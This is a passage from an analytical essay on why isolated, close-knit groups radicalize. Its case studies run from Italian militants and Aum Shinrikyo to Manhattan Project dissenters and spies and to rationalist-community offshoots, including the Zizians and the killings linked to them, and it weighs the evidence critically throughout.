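All of these conditions appear in the armed groups that della Porta compared in *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013). She studied left-wing and right-wing groups in Italy, the Basque separatists of ETA, and the Islamist militants who preceded and formed al-Qaeda. She drew on militants' life stories and other scholars' research.

Most underground groups she describes split off from a larger protest movement while it was in conflict with the police. In Italy in the 1970s, police charged demonstrations, some demonstrators came to the next one with sticks and petrol bombs, and eventually both sides used guns. Harsh policing drove many moderates back into private life, which left the protests to people ready to fight. It also radicalized some who stayed, out of solidarity with those who had been hurt. In Egypt in the 1990s, the police punished militants'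 relatives and whole villages, and people who had kept out of the conflict began to sympathize with the militants.

Radicalization had led these groups to go underground, and their isolation there radicalized them further. To avoid arrest, they divided into cells that knew little about one another. Getting weapons, money and hiding places took up more and more of their effort. Members saw hardly anyone except their comrades, and outsiders found it harder to follow or influence the groups' ideas. Della Porta thinks that going underground sets off a spiral of its own, which turns a political organization into something like a military sect.

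Governments sometimes made it harder to leave militant groups. When the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan ended, many Arab volunteers could not go home because their governments treated them as suspects and were likely to imprison or torture them. Hundreds went on to fight in Bosnia. Some might have given up fighting if they had been able to go somewhere safe.

This research explains well how such groups develop, but it can't show how often they do, because she chose groups that had become violent. She stresses that only "tiny minorities" respond this way to conditions that make other people more moderate. Former militants also have a motive to blame the police for what they did. Repression alone doesn't explain the violence, since ETA became more violent while Spain was becoming a democracy.

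### Heaven's Gate and the Democratic Workers Party

The sociologist Janja Lalich compared two very different groups in *Bounded Choice* (2004). Heaven's Gate was a religious group whose members believed a spacecraft would take them to a higher level of existence. Feminists founded the other group, the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organization in San Francisco that wanted a workers' revolution. Lalich had been a member of the party for about ten years.

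Their beliefs had almost nothing in common, but their daily lives were similar. Members of both groups took new names, handed over most of their money, lived with other members and had little time for anyone else. Both groups had a leader whom members did not feel able to question, and a goal that seemed important enough to justify any sacrifice. Lalich argues that people in this position still make choices, and may reason carefully about them, but only among the options that the group's beliefs leave open. She calls this bounded choice. For example, an exhausted party member could ask how to become a more disciplined revolutionary, but could hardly ask whether the party was worth the sacrifice.

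The two groups ended differently. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, including its leader Marshall Applewhite, killed themselves in a house near San Diego. Most of the people who had joined over the previous two decades had already left, so those who died were the most committed. The Democratic Workers Party broke up in the mid-1980s. While its leader, Marlene Dixon, was abroad, senior members began telling each other what they really thought of her. They found they agreed, and the members voted to expel her and dissolve the party.

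A demanding, closed group therefore doesn't have to end in disaster, even after ten years. The party's collapse also suggests that its members had stayed partly because they didn't know how many others had doubts. With only two cases, though, we can't tell whether honest conversation would have saved the members of Heaven's Gate, who seemed sincerely to look forward to leaving. Lalich's own membership gave her knowledge that few scholars have, but she was describing a group she had come to reject.

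### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of an isolated group and also one of the least reliable. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand.

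Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the group had avoided publicity until then, but now it eagerly looked for converts and announced that its goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. The book's explanation is that people who have sacrificed a lot for a belief, and have fellow believers to support them, find it easier to defend the belief than to give it up. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions.

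Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He concludes that the book's main claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. Martin's followers had been spreading her message for months before the prophecy failed. They had published the prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and tried to win over teenagers who came to the house. Three days before the expected flood, co-author Riecken wrote that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". After the prophecy failed, the group soon dissolved. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

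The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to observe. One paid observer invented a mystical dream about a flood, which Martin took as confirmation. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting her teachings, followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. His reply is weaker evidence than it seems that people stay loyal because of what they would lose by leaving, since he was trying to encourage a man who was only pretending to lose his faith. Martin did not write the message that the flood had been called off until Riecken had gone back inside and declared that his doubts were gone.

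Kelly overstates his case in places. He found no record that Laughead or his wife ever gave up the prophecy, and relies instead on their later silence about it. Martin's remark about not expecting a physical rescue could as easily be a new excuse as a confession. She and the Laugheads also kept believing in messages from space. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that their commitment to such beliefs deepened, and that the study's flaws do less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly seems to think.

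Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who works on dissonance, also defends the theory. According to *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the theory never implied that disproof always strengthens a belief or that the effect lasts forever, and many later experiments support it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't defend the book, which is mostly contradicted by the later studies of failed prophecies that Kelly cites. One Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts. Kelly adds that scholars overestimate how many groups survive a failed prophecy, because the ones that fall apart are harder to find.

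The LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling used the book as a source. The idea doesn't depend on the book, since the moderates who went home in Italy are a better example. But evaporative cooling doesn't happen in every group. Several of Martin's less committed followers left before or during the final night, and the rest soon separated too instead of becoming more extreme.

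### Monasteries, ships and the question of who joins

Being closed and close-knit is not enough to make a group dangerous. Monks, ships' crews and scientists on Antarctic research stations are more isolated than most political groups, and they almost never hurt anyone. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community that police link to several killings, are very unusual among such groups.

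Part of the explanation may be that sailors and monks have ways to leave. A sailor knows when the voyage will end and usually has a home to go back to. A Catholic monk spends at least a year as a novice and at least three more under temporary vows before he can take permanent ones. Senior clergy from outside also inspect his monastery. What a group believes probably matters too. If discussion pushes people further in the direction they already lean, monks should become more devout, but there is no reason to expect them to become violent. Isolation would then be most worrying in a group that already thinks it may have to harm someone for the greater good.

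A harder objection is that radical people may choose isolation. Someone who thinks society is corrupt has a reason to avoid it and look for others who agree. The surveys by Bélanger and colleagues fit this explanation well. Their scale of social alienation includes statements such as "I strive to be distant from the average Canadian", which describes a person who has withdrawn on purpose. In their model, people also come to justify violence before they look for a radical group. Similarly, 73 percent of the Chechen suicide bombers they discuss had sought out militant Islamist groups soon after losing their relatives, though the groups may then have radicalized these women further.

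Research on families helps a little in judging whether contact with extremists radicalizes people, because people don't choose their parents. Zych and Nasaescu (2022), in *Is radicalization a family issue?*, combined 33 studies with 148,081 participants. Having extremist relatives was related to radicalization at 0.26, which is nearly the same as a correlation of that size. This suggests that close contact with extremists has some influence, though relatives also share neighbourhoods and grievances, and a radical may recruit his brother. If losing close ties were a major cause, commitment to one's family should protect people, but its relation to radicalization was only −0.06. Zych and Nasaescu say they could not separate causes from correlates.

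Experiments give the clearest evidence about whether isolation or extreme views come first. In Colorado, researchers assembled the groups and measured opinions before anyone spoke, so the discussion must have caused at least some of the shift. In the experiment by Bélanger and colleagues, making people feel alienated increased their support for violence. Both experiments found short-term changes in what people said, and none has isolated people for years and observed what they did. A natural experiment might come closer. Some close-knit communities have more suitable applicants than places, and if they admitted applicants by lottery, researchers could compare those who got in with those who didn't.

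## Scientists and engineers who broke rules for a cause

Technical training doesn't keep people out of violent groups, and among Islamists it seems to be associated with joining them. In their 2016 book *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog tried to establish how overrepresented engineers are in these groups, and why.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

In the research behind the book, Gambetta and Hertog started with a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They could find out what 178 of the members had studied at university, and 78 of these, or 44 percent, had studied engineering. Islamic studies came second with 34. Engineers made up about 18 percent of male students in the countries these men came from. The odds of being an engineer were about three and a half times as high among the militants who had gone to university as among male students in those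 countries.

For other groups they had fewer cases, sometimes far fewer.

| Group | People with a known subject | Engineers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 178 | 78 | 44% |
| Islamist plotters in the West, up to 2006 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Saudi Islamists (some also in the first row) | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 | 11% |
| Far right in Germany and Austria | 29 | 6 | 21% |
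| Far right in the United States | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Far-left groups such as the Red Brigades in Italy and the Red Army Faction in Germany had many educated members but almost no engineers. Most of the graduates among them had studied law or the humanities. Partly for this reason, Gambetta and Hertog think Islamist and far-right extremism have more in common with each other than either has with the far left. The left-wing guerrilla groups of the 1970s in Turkey and Iran were exceptions, since they had many engineers.

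Peaceful Islamist movements also attract engineers, but they attract doctors, pharmacists and scientists at least as strongly. In the violent groups, engineers outnumbered those other professions by 78 to 23. So engineers seem unusual in how often they join violent groups rather than in how often they support political Islam.

One explanation is that engineers' careers were blocked. In much of the Middle East, engineering was among the hardest subjects to get into, and governments told engineering students that they would be the ones to modernize their countries. Then oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, jobs became scarce, and those left often went to people with connections. Saudi Arabia, where engineers were still in demand, had hardly any among its militants. This fits the explanation well, but the evidence covers one country and only 20 people.

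Gambetta and Hertog propose that a taste for order and definite answers explains why engineers were more likely than frustrated doctors to turn violent, and why they were so common among the few graduates in Western plots. Blocked careers can't explain either pattern. People who dislike ambiguity may prefer engineering to subjects with open questions, and may also prefer an ideology that promises a tidy, hierarchical society. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 58 percent of male engineers called themselves conservative, compared with 19 percent of male social scientists. Students already differed in the same way in their first two years, so engineering probably attracts such people more than it creates them.

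This part of the evidence is weak. American professors are very different from militants in Cairo. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates and barely more right-wing, though they were somewhat more likely to be both religious and right-wing than chance would predict (13.9 percent instead of 9.4). Nobody measured how much the militants themselves disliked ambiguity.

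Recruitment might also explain part of the pattern. According to a British intelligence dossier, extremists on university campuses were looking for students with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. If recruiters approach engineers more often, more engineers will join, even if engineers are no more willing than anyone else. IMechE, the British professional body for mechanical engineers, reports that the research found no evidence that technical skills explain the numbers. A group needs only a few people to make bombs, and many engineers in Hamas had management jobs. But recruiters may want engineers for their character. One jihadist training manual requires discipline, obedience and patience, which a recruiter might expect to find in an engineering faculty.

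The samples are also incomplete. Education data were missing for 120 of the 404 militants, and journalists and courts record more about leaders than about ordinary members. Reading Religion's critical review, *Engineers of Jihad*, argues that the book avoids the relationship between jihad and Islam. If something in the doctrine itself appeals to engineers, a study of their degrees and job prospects could miss it.

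Very few engineers join violent groups, and a lab can't work out which employees to worry about from a degree that most of them hold.

### How scientists joined Aum Shinrikyo

Statistics about degrees can't show how a scientist comes to accept killing. The best-documented case of scientists doing so is Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway. *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), a study for an American think tank by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), drew on interviews with and letters from former members, including several on death row.

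Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He taught that a catastrophe was coming and that enough spiritually advanced people could prevent it. Starting in 1986, his most committed followers gave Aum everything they owned and cut their ties with family and friends. Three people had done this by the end of that year, and 390 by the end of 1989.

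Several members of Aum Shinrikyo were scientists. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company, but he lost interest in his job and liked Aum's books on yoga and psychic powers. Fumihiro Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, wanted to understand the trances he fell into without training. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, had been looking since childhood for a rational explanation of his strange experiences. His parents shut him in their house to keep him away from Aum, but he escaped and joined.

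None of them seems to have joined to hurt anyone. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that Aum appealed to young people who felt excluded by Japan's competitive schools and companies. Almost all of his interviewees said its exercises had given them enormous energy, and some still missed it after learning about the murders.

### Killing as compassion

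Aum's crimes began after a member accidentally drowned during a religious exercise in September 1988, while the group was preparing to seek legal recognition as a religion. Asahara asked his senior followers for advice in a way that made his own wishes clear, and they secretly burned the body. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man who had witnessed the drowning, later decided to leave Aum. Asahara feared Taguchi would go to the police, and in February 1989 five senior members strangled Taguchi on Asahara's orders.

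Asahara gave a religious justification two months later, in a sermon about *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice for guiding a dying person's consciousness. In Asahara's version, someone who was building up bad karma would go to hell for eternity, so an enlightened person could kill him to give him a better rebirth. Lifton told Shainberg that Aum presented such killing as an act of compassion. Like the engineer's argument for sabotage, this reasoning sets an almost unlimited benefit against an ordinary moral rule, but here the victim is supposed to benefit.

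In Taguchi's case the doctrine looks like an excuse, since the killing came first, but it made later killings easier. In the autumn of 1989, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, was about to expose Aum's frauds. Asahara said the group would have to "poa" him, and six men killed Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son at home. Asahara told the killers they had done the family good.

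Nakagawa, one of the six, had become a monk only that August. He was anxious and depressed afterwards, so Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Twenty years later he told Danzig and colleagues that he had come out calm and trusting Asahara. When they asked whether the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

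In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and he received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He decided that ordinary people weren't worth saving. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* records that Aum then taught that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. Aum began trying to make biological weapons, and later chemical ones.

### Why nobody corrected Aum, and why so much of its work failed

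One of Taguchi's killers testified that Asahara assigned every crime to several people. They watched one another, and each assumed that somebody else would object if the group was doing something wrong. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that about a dozen insiders carried out the attacks, while many of the members who helped probably didn't know what they were working on. Each crime also gave the insiders another reason to stay, because they could go to prison if anyone talked.

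Secrecy and rank also ruined much of the technical work. All of Aum's biological attacks failed, and so did many of its chemical ones. Aum gave jobs to members it trusted, qualified or not. The head of the biological programme had specialized in the wrong branch of microbiology for the job. He kept his position despite repeated failures because his devotion and successful fundraising had earned him a high rank. Tsuchiya, a much better scientist, ranked lower. When he objected to a poor method in 1994, Murai reprimanded him harshly.

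When a project failed, members could always blame someone else's part of it, and they couldn't ask an outside expert who was right. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Members who couldn't tell him that his equipment didn't work were probably even less likely to object that his plans were evil.

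Aum kept trying. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly attacked the subway with sarin, a nerve agent. The attack killed 13 people, and more than 6,000 were counted as injured, though Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred had severe physical injuries. With more time to prepare, Aum could have killed many more.

The main witnesses had a motive to say that they had only obeyed orders. Danzig and colleagues consider them somewhat credible because they spoke long after their convictions and often accepted blame. Lifton's evidence is thinner. Introvigne points out in *Killing Fields* that Lifton didn't speak Japanese and formally interviewed only ten former members. Lifton also lists seven traits of "world-destroying cults", such as a belief in altruistic killing. He developed the list by studying Aum, so finding all seven traits in Aum doesn't test the list.

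Lifton also doubts that Aum was a harmless group that turned bad under outside pressure. He thinks Asahara had delusions of grandeur from the beginning. If so, the scientists gave up their judgment to a man who was already dangerous, rather than gradually corrupting a good organization. His early teaching gave them little reason to suspect he was dangerous.

### The Manhattan Project: resigning, reporting and petitioning

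The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, had a much better reason for making a weapon. Many were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Germany was losing the war, and some of the scientists worried about what their own side would do with the bomb, though they responded in very different ways.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the atomic bomb project in December 1944. He worked in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and had joined because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned that Germany had abandoned its programme, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. His superiors let him go if he didn't tell his colleagues why, so his example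 couldn't influence them, and the work continued. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He published his account of leaving only in 1985, and some historians doubt parts of it.

James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, worked at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. When he joined, he secured a promise that he could present his views to a senior official before the government decided how to use the bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues argued in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and wreck the chance of international control, and they recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington, but he couldn't see the secretary of war and left it with an assistant. A few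 days later, four senior physicists on an official panel advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's group, then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 69 colleagues signed with him. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as his superiors wished. The project's military leaders delayed it until 1 August, when it reached the War Department five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

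So the official channels did not change the decision. But Franck and Szilard kept their right to speak, and after the war they and other project scientists campaigned openly. They helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946.

### The spies

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began spying in 1941. He later said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western Allies were letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other. In his confession he described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia". In 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and he served nine.

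Hall was an American physicist at Los Alamos who had just turned 19 when he contacted Soviet agents in New York in October 1944. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if another economic depression brought fascists to power in the United States. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its best evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret, so prosecutors never charged him. His actions became public in the 1990s.

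Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected physicist on the project, shared Hall's worry about an arms race, and in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. They refused, and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing. As a junior physicist, Hall had little chance of even reaching the people in charge through official channels, but he doesn't seem to have tried.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Hall's contribution is hard to separate from Fuchs's, because the two men described the same weapon without knowing about each other. Hall's information may have been most useful as confirmation, since Soviet officials worried that their sources were feeding them lies.

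### Was Hall right?

Hall's defenders, including his wife Joan, argue that he helped prevent a nuclear war. The American military drew up plans for atomic attacks on Soviet cities in the late 1940s, and without a nuclear rival, the United States might have used the bomb again in Korea or China. Hall also took no money, and the Soviet Union was an American ally when he acted.

Hall's critics answer that he armed Stalin, who had already killed millions of his own people. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of the first Soviet test, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder, though the communist victory in China may have mattered more. The United States also had a monopoly on the bomb for four years after the war and never used it again, which counts against Hall's main fear.

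In 1997 Hall said he had been immature, far too sure of himself, and wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but he still thought "that brash youth had the right end of the stick".

His admission weakens his defence more than he seems to have realized. Whether it was safer for two countries to have the bomb depended heavily on what the second country was like, and he got that wrong. The balance of terror may have prevented a war, but he couldn't have known that it would, and nobody could take the secret back if it didn't. He also made the decision for everyone else, which is what Bostrom and colleagues warn about. At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so the others' caution made no difference.

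Two-person control, the later rule that nobody may handle a nuclear weapon alone, wouldn't have stopped Hall or Fuchs, because they carried the secrets in their heads.

### Common features and missing cases

Intelligence and scientific training did not protect Aum's chemists or the physicists who spied. Tsuchiya wanted rational explanations, and Hall had an argument for spying that people still take seriously. But Aum's killers and Hall kept their plans from almost everyone who might have found the mistake. The killers discussed murder only with Asahara and one another, and Hall confided in a college friend who shared his politics. Franck and Szilard instead presented their reasoning to people who could reject it, and who did reject it.

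Having no effective way to object is a less consistent feature. Egyptian engineers had few lawful ways to oppose their government, and Hall had little hope of influencing his. But Franck and Szilard didn't become spies when Washington ignored them. A close group isn't necessary. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who mailed bombs to people he blamed for modern technology, worked alone.

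All of this evidence comes from cases chosen because of how they ended. Even if ten violent groups of scientists were all secretive and had a leader whom nobody questioned, those features would explain little if a thousand peaceful laboratories, companies and monasteries shared them. CNAS (2011) quotes a comparison of extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless and some are loaded. To judge the risk, we would need to know how many groups there are in total, but hardly anyone has counted the ones in which nothing happened.

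Gambetta and Hertog do better than most because they compared violent Islamists with peaceful ones. Researchers could similarly compare Aum with the thousands of other new religions Japan has had. One of these is Agonshu, which Asahara had earlier belonged to and which also encouraged followers to devote themselves to it and break off contact with their families. Researchers could count how many of these groups recruited scientists, expected a catastrophe and obeyed a single leader without hurting anyone.

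Technical groups that disagreed strongly and stayed within the law are harder to find in the records. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 are famous because it exploded. If their managers had listened, the launch would have been postponed, and few people outside the company would have heard about the argument.

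## Groups and attackers moved by the danger of AI

The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a long series of blog posts in which Yudkowsky tried to teach people to think more clearly. Its members meet on the forum LessWrong and in shared houses in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many also belong to effective altruism, the movement that Bankman-Fried funded. Rationalists were among the first people to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Most of them live ordinary lives, but the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with strange beliefs, and authorities link one of them to six deaths.

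For the essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who works on animal welfare, interviewed ten people connected with these groups, as well as people who remembered the community's early years. Unlike most work on groups that went wrong, the essay compares them with groups that shared many of the same ideas and turned out fine. Brennan knew several interviewees personally, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These interviewees probably spoke more openly than they would have to a reporter, but Brennan may also have judged them more kindly. Ten interviews can suggest why groups go wrong, but they are too few to show how common each cause is.

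### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research was an independent organization whose staff worked in many small groups, on subjects ranging from human history to cryptocurrency. Some tried to build a complete theory of psychology. They charted one another's goals and beliefs, and practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only briefly irritated.

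Later, some researchers decided that mental processes could jump from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually, people in some of the groups had to work around each other's beliefs about demons to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries, and the organization split into factions that fought with occult rituals. Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one person. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions.

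Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, depended much more on one man, its leader Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Dill taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and picked apart the choices of people outside the camp to prove it. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again.

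When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked a few other followers for their opinion. If three thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Even if each of the four had only a one in four chance of siding with him, independently of the others, he would find at least one supporter about 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and the objector would never hear from those who disagreed.

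### Why some groups went wrong and others didn't

Brennan traces part of the trouble to two habits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. The other is "agency", pursuing one's goals even if that means doing something unusual or against the rules. Both can be useful, and Brennan credits them with the community's early and correct views about COVID-19. But acting on a mistaken belief can do more harm than just holding it, as when someone uses a wrong theory of psychology to decide how to treat people.

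Distrust of experts makes such mistakes harder to catch. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some rationalists reject ordinary authorities and then reach poor conclusions of their own. Others look for someone who seems wiser than the experts and let that person think for them.

The stakes of AI add to the pressure. If humanity may soon die out, being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet most people don't have the skills to work on AI safety. Some therefore join any project that promises to help, or spend hours trying to fix whatever in themselves stops them from being useful. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed, and that any sacrifice of their time, money or energy was therefore justified if it might cheer him up. This is the engineer's argument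 on a small scale, because the promised benefit is so large that any ordinary sacrifice looks trivial.

Leverage's researchers became isolated partly by accident. They lived together to save money, and the organization gave them meals and transport, handled their post and helped them through mental health crises. Some could hardly cope alone after they left. The research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was happening in the others. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage's staff had to defend their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them.

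Many members of these groups also had nowhere else to go. They were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join. Brennan attributes this to rejection by their families and the difficulty of finding friends who accept them. People with so few alternatives have more to lose by leaving, so they put up with more.

But poor prospects and a belief in enormous stakes didn't ruin everyone. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Others who lived in groups like this remember learning to drive, playing games and writing blog posts.

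When Brennan asked people in the troubled groups what they did all day, they described tense ten-hour conversations about one another's motives, including one about why somebody had eaten the last chip and what it meant. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when the outside world can show them they are wrong. Nobody can check a theory about a friend's motives that way. By contrast, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

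The best evidence for this comes from inside Leverage, where the group that set up a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal while the groups that held marathon psychology sessions did not. All of them belonged to the same organization, so its leaders or location can't explain the difference. But conflict could also have led to the long conversations, since people who are already in conflict have more reason to talk about their relationships. Brennan also writes that the community keeps producing such inward-looking groups, and that most of them only waste their members' time. Long conversations are therefore a reasonable warning sign, but nobody has shown that they cause the harm.

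### The six deaths linked to the Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for the friends and followers of Jack LaSota, who calls herself Ziz. Most were young, talented computer scientists. They were anarchists and vegans who regarded eating meat as a grave wrong, and they feared what AI might do to all sentient life. LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements, but she fell out with their institutions, and CFAR stopped inviting her to its events. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a CFAR retreat, where she and another protester wore robes and masks. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends are a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

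Some of the group later lived in trucks and trailers on land that Curtis Lind owned in Vallejo, California. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and he sued them. The first of the deaths followed from that dispute.

| Event | Who died | Defendants | Latest known state of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind in Vallejo, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, one of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
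| Shooting at a house in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder charges since June 2026; she had earlier denied any part in it |
| Stabbing in Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Shooting at a traffic stop in Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, one of the group | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no trial yet |

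Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group. A border agent shot Bauckholt. Lind, who lost an eye and was impaled with a sword in the first attack, said he shot Borhanian in self-defense. Prosecutors charged two of his alleged attackers with her murder because California law can hold people responsible for a death their own crime provokes.

In February 2026 seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). By early December, no verdict had been reported in any of the killings. LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland but no charge for any of the deaths, and a federal judge has ordered an evaluation of her fitness to stand trial. One of the 2019 protesters, who says they broke with the others in 2022, pleaded no contest to misdemeanours this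 year. Police have not connected that person with the killings.

The facts of the Vermont shooting are in dispute. Prosecutors say that Youngblut opened fire on Maland. Her lawyers have told the court there are reasons to doubt the officers' accounts (Keays 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). They also say the agents knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa but still wanted to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" (Elder-Connors 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). Neither point settles who fired first. At the case's first hearing in over a year, the judge complained about delays in sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

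### Did the Zizians' beliefs cause the violence?

Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, lack of sleep and the leader's manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed with this view of their own groups, and Brennan disagrees with it in the case of the Zizians. Brennan says they attacked their landlord and fought the police because of an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) that held that one should always escalate when threatened.

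The idea behind this is sensible. A blackmailer who spends $10 on a threat, hoping to get $100, profits on average only if more than one in ten victims pay. Threatening someone known never to pay wastes money, so a firm policy of refusing can protect a person better than judging each threat separately.

But the policy works only if the other person knows about it and can decide to leave her alone. A border agent who stops a car doesn't know the driver's views on decision theory, and if she shoots at him, his colleagues will shoot back. Escalation can also make the other side more dangerous. One of Lind's tenants allegedly brandished a knife at him after he sued for the rent. Lind responded by carrying a pistol, and he shot two people during the attack in 2022.

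Brennan's best evidence that the Zizians' theory was more than an excuse is that they argued for it for years before anyone was hurt. Brennan adds that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have coerced him. This doesn't rule out pressure from someone else in the group. Snyder and Youngblut seem to have applied for a marriage licence together, so he may have been close to at least one other member.

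Brennan's confidence also goes beyond the evidence. Brennan could find no former members and warns that anything the essay says about the Zizians is therefore speculative, but then calls the evidence about their motives "unequivocal". The essay was also written before any trial. If Youngblut's lawyers turn out to be right about the traffic stop, the stop might be a poor example of anyone acting on decision theory.

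Some of the alleged motives are also ordinary. Lind was due to testify against the people accused of attacking him, and prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to prevent it. Criminals with no interest in philosophy kill witnesses for the same reason. Michelle Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year. None of the dead outside the group was involved in building AI.

Mental illness may have contributed. Courts have ordered competency evaluations of LaSota and Dao, but these assess whether a defendant can currently follow the proceedings and help her lawyer, so they provide little evidence of her state of mind at the time of a crime. The group's attempts to sleep with one half of the brain at a time probably left people exhausted and less able to notice a bad argument.

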